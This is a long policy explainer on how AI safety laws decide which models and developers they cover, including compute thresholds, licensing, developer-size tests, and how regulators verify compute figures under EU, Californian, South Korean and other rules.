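# Which AI models should safety evaluation and reporting rules cover? Scope by model scale, licensing and distribution channel

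## What a scope rule decides

Whether a company that has trained a new AI model must test its safety or submit a report depends on the scope rule of each law that might apply. A scope rule is the set of provisions that determine who must comply with a law, for which models and from when.

Safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Either the developer or an outsider can do the testing. Reporting means giving a regulator or the public the test results, risk assessments or notices of incidents. Lawmakers have aimed both duties mainly at frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The European Union, California and New York have such laws, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a think-tank primer. The EU's AI Act imposes cybersecurity and reporting duties on models with "systemic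 risk", while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require incident reports and published reports that include risk assessments. Which models each law covers depends on its exact wording. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions, is based on the premise that changing a few words can alter how far a law reaches.

### Compute, weights and access

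The measure lawmakers use most is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model. It is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, and doesn't measure how fast the chips run (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Training compute excludes the operations a model uses to answer requests, a process called inference.

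Even the word "training" needs a definition. Pistillo and colleagues note that it usually covers only the final run of basic training. California's statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), also counts any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and other material changes by the developer.

Training produces model weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the network. This is called API access, and the developer can still cut a customer off. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. OpenAI released GPT-4 through an API, Meta released Llama 3.3 with open weights, and Google kept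 an earlier model, Gopher, internal.

### The parts of a scope rule

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, and where and when it applies. Safety laws need a slightly finer division: the thing regulated, the quantity or fact used to decide coverage, the cut-off, the event that starts the duty, the territorial link, the exemptions, and the procedure for updating the other elements.

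A rule may regulate a model, a developer, a release, a transfer of the technology to someone else, or a use such as screening job applicants. A company with one enormous model and fifty small ones would have to test the enormous one under a law about models, but might have to report on everything it does under a law about developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large businesses that build the most powerful models, much as American law already regulates insurers and financial firms. Schuett warns against regulating "AI" as such, because common definitions of the term include game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some also exclude systems that fail at their goals, such as a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. He wants lawmakers to name the risk they care about and then its main causes, such as a particular application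 or capability.

A scope rule next sets its trigger, which is either a fact or a quantity with a cut-off. Some triggers need no number, such as whether a developer has published the weights. Novelty can also be a trigger. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point to the US law on toxic substances, under which any chemical missing from the regulator's list is "new" and needs a licence. A similar rule for AI would cover poorly understood models and stop covering each one as regulators became familiar with it. Where the trigger is a number, the exact value will always look a bit arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, their comments on that draft, respond that governments set speed limits even though choosing 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is also arbitrary.

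A rule with two tests also has to join them with "and" or "or", and the choice can reverse the rule's effect. Bullock and colleagues trace this choice through SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. That would have covered capable models trained with fewer operations in later years. The final version required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million, which would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. In 2024, the cost test made no difference because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million.

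A reporting duty can start long after a company meets the rule's definition. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a large enough model, but its transparency report on that model is due only by the time it deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, other than one that receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. So if the company in the opening question has kept its model in-house, it doesn't owe California a transparency report on it yet, although the largest developers must give the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

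The territorial link determines whether a company's location exempts it from a rule, and often location does not. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which Schuett quotes, applied to providers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they were established, and to those outside the EU whose systems' output people used there. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, is a US federal bill that has not become law. Its territorial link is that the developer operates "in interstate or foreign commerce".

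Exemptions then remove some models or companies from the rule's scope or reduce their duties. Arnold and Bernardo describe several options. A carve-out excludes a whole class, such as small businesses. Tiers impose lighter duties on some of those covered, so a small firm might file reports without running the evaluations. An exemption process releases a particular model later, perhaps after months of deployment without materially adding to the risk. They think that many disputes over where to set a threshold are really about the burden on one kind of company, and that a carve-out often addresses the complaint better than a different threshold would. For open-source models, they suggest a general exemption that regulators could narrow if there were evidence of added risk and milder restrictions would not be enough.

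### Three meanings of "licensed model"

Debates about scope often turn on whether a model is "licensed", and people use the word for three unrelated things.

Licensing may mean government permission to train or release a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the government should consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. In 2024, four senators proposed licensing models before deployment, as Pistillo and colleagues record.

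A model may be called "licensed" because an export authority has cleared it, or the technology in it, to go to a foreign recipient. That clearance concerns the destination, and the authority need not have judged whether people at home can use the model safely.

"Licensed" may also mean that the developer offers the model under its own terms for what others may do with it. These terms are a private contract or grant of rights, so a model can have a generous licence and freely downloadable weights without any official having reviewed it. A proposal to test "licensed models" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the kind of licence. Below, "government licence" means official permission, "export licence" means clearance to send technology abroad, and "release licence" means the developer's terms.

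### Why not cover every model

One reason to limit a rule's scope is that the cost of tests and paperwork burdens a company of ten people more than a company of ten thousand. Other fields of law allow for this. For example, the US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue from its record-keeping duties. California's legislators said in the opening findings of SB 53 that they wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

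Regulators also have limited capacity, because someone competent has to read the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, cites an estimate that a US agency's mandatory cyber incident reporting scheme will cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. It adds that some reporting schemes in other fields set their criteria so broadly that they risked burying the useful reports.

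The remaining reason is that a few models may carry most of the severe risk. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and sometimes have abilities that their developers did not foresee. This argument is good for general-purpose models but much weaker for specialised ones. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with a large language model. California's legislators concede in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

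### Two ways to get the line wrong

Schuett calls a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to regulate. A rule is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should have covered. Most rules are both, and it helps to quantify both errors.

Suppose developers have released 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A rule covers 20 models, of which 7 are dangerous. It misses 3 of the 10 dangerous models, and 13 of the 20 models it covers are harmless.

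| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Not covered | 3 | 177 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

This rule is far better than chance, since 20 models drawn at random would include one dangerous model on average. Whether it is good enough depends on the duty it imposes. Filling in 13 needless forms is a small burden for finding 7 dangerous models, but needlessly holding back 13 models for a year to await a government licence is a serious one. Missing 3 dangerous models might be tolerable or disastrous, depending on what they can do.

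Moving the cut-off usually reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose a looser version of the rule covers 60 models, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. It misses only one dangerous model, but 51 of the models it covers are harmless. Reducing both errors together requires a quantity that tracks danger more closely.

Covering a harmless model is also an easier error to notice than missing a dangerous one. A regulator who reads the tests on the 20 covered models will in time find that 13 are harmless, and the companies concerned will complain. The 3 dangerous models among the other 180 will go unnoticed because no one is required to test them. Experience with a rule will therefore tend to produce more evidence that it is too broad than that it is too narrow, even when both are true.

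### What a useful threshold must do

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. They sort these quantities into four families, each with precedents outside AI.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere | When the figure becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees escape some injury records | At any time |
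| The cost of the model | Training compute | US clean-air permits, from 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After development |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After deployment |

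Bommasani and colleagues first advise choosing the quantity that sets a rule's scope to suit the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to shelter start-ups can use revenue or headcount, and one that fears misuse can use models' results in tests of dangerous capabilities. The quantity must also be known early enough for developers to meet the duties that depend on it. A developer can hardly follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied. People must agree on how to measure the quantity, and outsiders should be able to check it. An earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a warning that such a policy can lead to widespread "null compliance".

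No quantity does well on every criterion. Bommasani and colleagues rate generic measures of company size poorly, because small firms can build influential models (their example is DeepSeek in China), while a headcount test would cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Developers can estimate training compute early and by fairly settled methods, but it predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't reflect how a model reaches its users. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as a simple first filter. Evaluation results and observed impact relate most directly to the aims of safety policy, but there is no agreement on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who is using it.

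Arnold and Bernardo rate compute somewhat higher. Their further tests include how hard the measure is to evade and how clearly a company can foresee that a rule will apply to it. Compute does fairly well on both, but worse on staying accurate over time. Arnold and Bernardo would pair it with capability evaluations, which come closer to measuring the risk itself. The underlying weakness, according to Bullock and colleagues, is that compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so a rule can stray from its purpose at either step.

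### Keeping the line where it belongs

Similar drift affected US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, until the metric no longer made sense. For several years, according to Bullock and colleagues, the controls were "ineffective at best". Bommasani and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as changing the threshold.

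Laws differ on who may make the change. The EU's legislators let the Commission amend the compute threshold. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lets the state's Department of Technology only advise. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether and how to update definitions such as "frontier model". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, draws the same contrast and worries that legal definitions will diverge as each jurisdiction revises its own. A US federal agency with power to update a definition would usually have to publish a proposal and take public comments, a process that can last from several months to several years.

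One concern about giving an agency this power is that officials will stretch a law about extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots. To prevent this, Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause in the statute. It could limit updates to the most advanced models in at least one field, or to models that substantially raise the risk of a named harm. They would also require reviews on a fixed timetable, so that companies can anticipate changes, and enough expert staff to act between reviews when the technology advances too quickly to wait for the next one.

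## Scope by training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a typical language model with one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each active parameter takes part in per token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the error. Some models route each token through only part of their network, and only the parameters in that part count as active.

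Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is almost ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 4% below the threshold in California's SB 53. The company then fine-tunes the model using 5% as much compute as the first run, or 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 1.008 × 10^26. This exceeds the SB 53 threshold, but only because the law counts later fine-tuning as well as the first run.

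### What belongs in the count

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) would exclude fine-tuning from the compute total. The research that links compute to performance measured only the first large training run, called pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the total would have to be re-measured each time. But the paper also reports that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A final stage that uses little compute can therefore make a model much more capable while adding little to the total.

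Developers have since moved more of the work into later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly updates the deployed model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. They say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. Heim is an author of both studies.

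Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers must count the operations used to generate private synthetic data toward the systemic-risk threshold. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

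Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on processors with an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second. At 50% of peak speed, the total is about 10^23 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations on similar chips would take roughly 10,000 of them running at full theoretical speed for a year.

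The Commission accepts either method if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. If a developer estimates 9.6 × 10^25, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the EU's threshold, but it includes California's.

### The lines in law

| Rule | Line, in operations | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
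| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models using biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guideline | Documentation and copyright duties | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25, as a presumption | Safety evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | Applies since August 2025 |
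| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus two other tests | Risk management, incident reports | In force since January 2026; accounts of its decree conflict |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs above a compute threshold, including planned ones, and about how they protected the model weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate provision covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast enough networking, whatever their owners used them for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order showed that governments can administer reporting based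 on compute, but nobody tested how accurate reports from a developer with a reason to mislead would be.

The lower of the EU's two compute thresholds helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission looks for training that used more than 10^23 operations and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The Commission first proposed a lower figure but dropped it because the models that justified it came from academic groups and research non-profits. Its examples show that a smaller model can use more compute if it is trained on more data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with 600 million parameters exceeded it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.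 The test is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the category even at 10^24 operations.

The Act requires safety evaluation from the higher compute threshold, where it presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must estimate training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold. It may argue that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, for instance by submitting test scores. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model harmless, because designing and checking safeguards is part of what the law requires.

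The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) let it use estimates of training cost, time or energy instead of a count of operations for these decisions.

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original's training. For the model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this rule applies only to such downstream companies. The original developer's own updates remain part of the same model, however large. The downstream company's duties cover only its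 own changes.

A company that modifies a model often won't know how much compute went into the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the company then uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 if it isn't. If the developer of the 9.6 × 10^25 model doesn't disclose that figure and nobody can estimate it, the threshold for modifiers is about 3.3 × 10^24, a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

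Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in its notice of the decree that would implement the Act. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes two more conditions. The system must be state of the art, and it must have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. All three conditions must hold, so a model could leave the rule's scope once it is no longer state of the art. A company that modifies a covered system can also become responsible for it, for example by retraining a third or more of its parameters, whereas the EU applies its one-third threshold to compute.

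But according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the final decree omits the safety provisions that the ministry had announced in draft. This is hard to reconcile with *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025), which reported a month before the law took effect that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. Eichen's account fits the ministry's stated plan and seems more likely to be right, though a company close to the compute threshold would want to read the decree itself. Such a company's immediate exposure is small in any case, because the maximum fine is 30 million won and the ministry has promised at least a year's grace before imposing any.

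### Cost in place of operations

The $100 million cost test in the final version of SB 1047 would in effect have raised the bill's compute threshold over time, according to *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay critical of such rules in the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

The effective threshold is whichever is larger, 10^26 operations or the number of operations that $100 million buys at market prices. If the price of a 10^26 run fell to $50 million, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and at $10 million it would rise to 10^27. This would happen without a new vote by the legislature, and companies with small budgets would stay outside the law. But it is a problem for a lawmaker worried about a particular danger, because falling prices let more people train a model of a given ability, and the cost test would exempt that model just as they became able to afford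 it.

Under SB 1047's fixed threshold, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have made it a new model, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The EU's one-third rule sets almost the same threshold for a model trained with about 9 × 10^25 operations, but for a model trained with ten times as much compute, the EU threshold would be ten times higher.

### Compute as a first filter

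Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look. They don't claim that compute measures danger, and they want regulators to decide what safeguards a model needs based on later evidence, such as capability tests.

The case for using training compute to set the scope of rules starts from scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and a model's error rate. Errors fall fairly smoothly as compute increases, but practical abilities improve less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. In either case, a regulator can use compute to estimate roughly how capable a model is overall,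 but not to determine which specific tasks it can do.

Training compute is easier to calculate than the alternatives and available earlier. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold mostly covers companies that can afford to comply. Developers can't easily stay below the threshold without sacrificing capability, because with a given training method, less compute generally produces a weaker model.

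Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written after the veto of SB 1047, argues that judging every model by its actual dangers would require expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly can't help anyone build a weapon. Start-ups would suffer most. With a compute threshold as a filter, only a handful of models need the tests, and only the test results can lead to restrictions.

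Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, provided regulators could lift any that proved unnecessary. They add that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. A biased hiring tool, for example, does harm regardless of its size.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), sets out her objections.

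Hooker argues first that compute is a poor guide to ability, because better data, design and fine-tuning can all improve a model without a bigger training run. Cohere points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, and charts many other small models that match or beat larger ones on a public leaderboard. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute than they look, because they rank models by parameters, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it is trained on enough text. They also tend to set newer models against older ones. Transformer replies that, at any given time, the leading language models have been the ones with the most training compute. A rule that uses compute to identify frontier models relies on that pattern. A rule meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability needs a much closer link between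 compute and ability, and Hooker's argument is stronger there.

She also argues that a model's risk depends on its training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use it, as well as on its ability. Heim and Koessler agree, calling compute "an even cruder proxy" for risk than for capability, so they would seldom use it for more than triggering scrutiny. Their argument supports a duty to notify or to test, but it would not justify a ban above 10^26 operations.

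Cohere also complains that there is no settled way to count operations, which encourages developers to manage the count rather than the danger. Heim and Koessler argue that the details matter little because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year, so a disputed 20% amounts to a few weeks of growth. That is fair for the industry as a whole, but the details still matter to a company at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, because its legal duties depend on them.

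The primer also objected that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would watch for future dangers and neglect present ones. Transformer answers that the thresholds are meant to catch dangers before they arrive, and that fake sexual images and racial bias need other laws. Part of the objection is now out of date, because many models exceed 10^25 FLOP.

### Where the measurement falls short

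A model's training total can leave out some of the compute behind its abilities. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and the small model picks up abilities that took far more compute to create. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute that trained the large "parent" model. This is partly practical, since one parent may be used to train hundreds of models, and counting its whole training run toward each would put them all over the threshold. But the exclusion makes a distilled model's total a poor guide to how capable it is.

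The guidelines, by contrast, count the compute used to train existing weights towards a new model that builds on or merges them. This gives a more accurate total, but the developer may have no way of knowing how much compute was used to train the existing weights.

Compute at the time of use is a bigger problem. A model that can work on a question for longer, or try several answers and choose among them, often does better with no change to its weights. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this approach prominent. Hyperdimensional's essay argues that the first versions of o1 would probably have escaped SB 1047, a bill lawmakers wrote for the next generation of frontier models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the compute thresholds of the EU and of Executive Order 14110 impose no duties based on the compute a model uses after training, but it still considers training compute workable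 as a preliminary screen. If the count included use, a popular model's total would grow every day and the developer couldn't know it in advance.

Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several data centres, doesn't change the total training compute, but each site's operator knows only that site's share. The technique is difficult because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the same set of weights, and in 2024 even its advocates didn't know how far it would progress. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to a government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

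### How many models cross the lines

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch calculates training compute from what developers disclose about a model's size, data or hardware. When they disclose too little, it estimates a likely range from the model's test performance and the developer's resources. The count therefore relies partly on educated guesses, and it leaves out models that companies haven't announced.

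Forecasts agree that the number of models above compute thresholds will grow steeply. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It extended the growth of the largest training runs and assumed that other models would keep trailing them in the usual pattern. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started with the total compute likely to be available for training and divided it among models of different sizes. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. These are 90% ranges, and the top of each is about three times the bottom.

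Both methods rely on past scaling patterns, which developers can break. Epoch later concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. A compute threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, so this may have been a pause in the trend, though it involved the leading company's leading product.

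### Who can check the figure

Regulators get training compute figures from developers. Ansari's hardware study found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures or to find out whether a company had declared all its training runs. Outsiders can't recalculate the figures without knowing the number of parameters and tokens, and they have no estimates of either for the closed models of 2026. Even in early 2025, according to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had described its training in detail.

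A regulator with a right to see documents can better estimate training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must cover the computing resources and energy used for it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and developers must give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials could then estimate the total compute once from parameters and tokens and again from chip-hours, and question the developer if the estimates differ. Erben and colleagues propose this comparison along with protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people to know of a training run that the company never declared.

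Cloud companies also hold evidence, because they bill for chips by the hour. Ansari rates the use of these billing records as feasible now, but each company sees only its own customers, and developers that train in their own data centres leave no such records. In cooperative settings, software has distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy, but no one has systematically tested it on operators who are trying to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training a model or doing other work, such as climate simulation.

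Counters built into the chips would come closest to independent measurement, but they are also the furthest from being available. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years before enough chips have them. For now, a regulator can check a cooperative company's figure fairly well but has much weaker means of detecting a false one.

### Moving the line

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad for a law about frontier models and too narrow for a law about a particular capability. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers many models well behind the frontier. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that this requirement halves every nine months. At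 that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after two and a half years.

Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator might have good reason to raise or lower the compute threshold. Efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. The regulator should raise it if tests show that models just above it pose little risk, or if small companies begin to train models above it. They would also consider how many people are trying to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

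A threshold written into a statute, such as California's 10^26, lets companies plan, but it stays the same until legislators change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold and add other indicators, but the AI Act contains no formula for adjusting the number. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly, but his September 2026 survey still lists it as 10^25.

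Erben and colleagues think that compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which suggests comparing models with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning tested one such rule, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, keeping the number of reports manageable, while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number each year. However, a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest run to tell whether the rule applied, so a regulator would have to collect those figures in confidence and announce a cut-off.

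Ranking models by training compute also relies on the assumption that the largest models are the dangerous ones. The rule would stop covering a model that could help someone make a pathogen once rivals had trained models more than ten times larger, even though the model would be just as dangerous as before. Ranking suits a law meant to discover new dangers early, since the next one will probably come from one of the largest models, but it needs a companion rule for dangers that regulators already know about.

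## Scope by the size of the developer

A law can also select developers by size, usually measured by revenue or spending on AI research. The main argument is that some risks depend on how a company behaves, so examining its models one at a time won't reveal them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this case at length. Ball later joined the White House science office and then OpenAI.

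### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about how a company handles its models would miss some of the company's other failures. It might invent a powerful training method and guard it so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems it relies on for safety. Its managers might also quietly abolish an internal safeguard against such failures.

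A company's models can also be more dangerous in combination than individually. One model might be able to carry out long tasks autonomously but have no training on secret pathogen data, while a weaker model at the same company has been trained on it. Dozens of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them took much compute to train.

If rules apply to the company, regulators also don't have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a duty to report on each "new" model could apply to trivial changes or miss important ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a large developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability in the models it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely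 to greatly increase capability or add serious risk.

They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A medicine, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory because of what its manufacturer does next. A model that a company runs on its own servers is more like the bank's product, because the company keeps changing it and has to keep defending it. The comparison fits an open-weight model less well, because the developer can't control copies that others have downloaded.

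A test of company size is also easier to administer. Companies already calculate their revenue for tax authorities and investors, and accountants often audit it. Regulators have no independent technical way to check training compute. The leading companies also change less often than the leading models, so lawmakers would need to update the test less frequently.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Research spending is closer to the risky activity than revenue is, but harder to audit. A company with several kinds of research would have to decide which salaries and chips to count, and it could argue that a project wasn't aiming at general-purpose abilities.

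### California's two tiers

SB 53 covers companies based on the models they train, then regulates much of what those companies do. A frontier developer is one that has begun to train a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

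Every frontier developer must provide a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, these developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose imminent danger.

Only large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists topics the framework must cover, including the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns with executives, as Lawfare reports, and must send summaries of their internal-use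 assessments to the state.

Wharton lists risk assessment results among the things every frontier developer must publish. New York and Illinois, which based their laws on SB 53, require these results only from large developers, and SB 53 probably does the same. In those two states, a smaller frontier developer's transparency report must give only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The developer could meet this requirement without saying whether it had tested whether the model could help with weapons.

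SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

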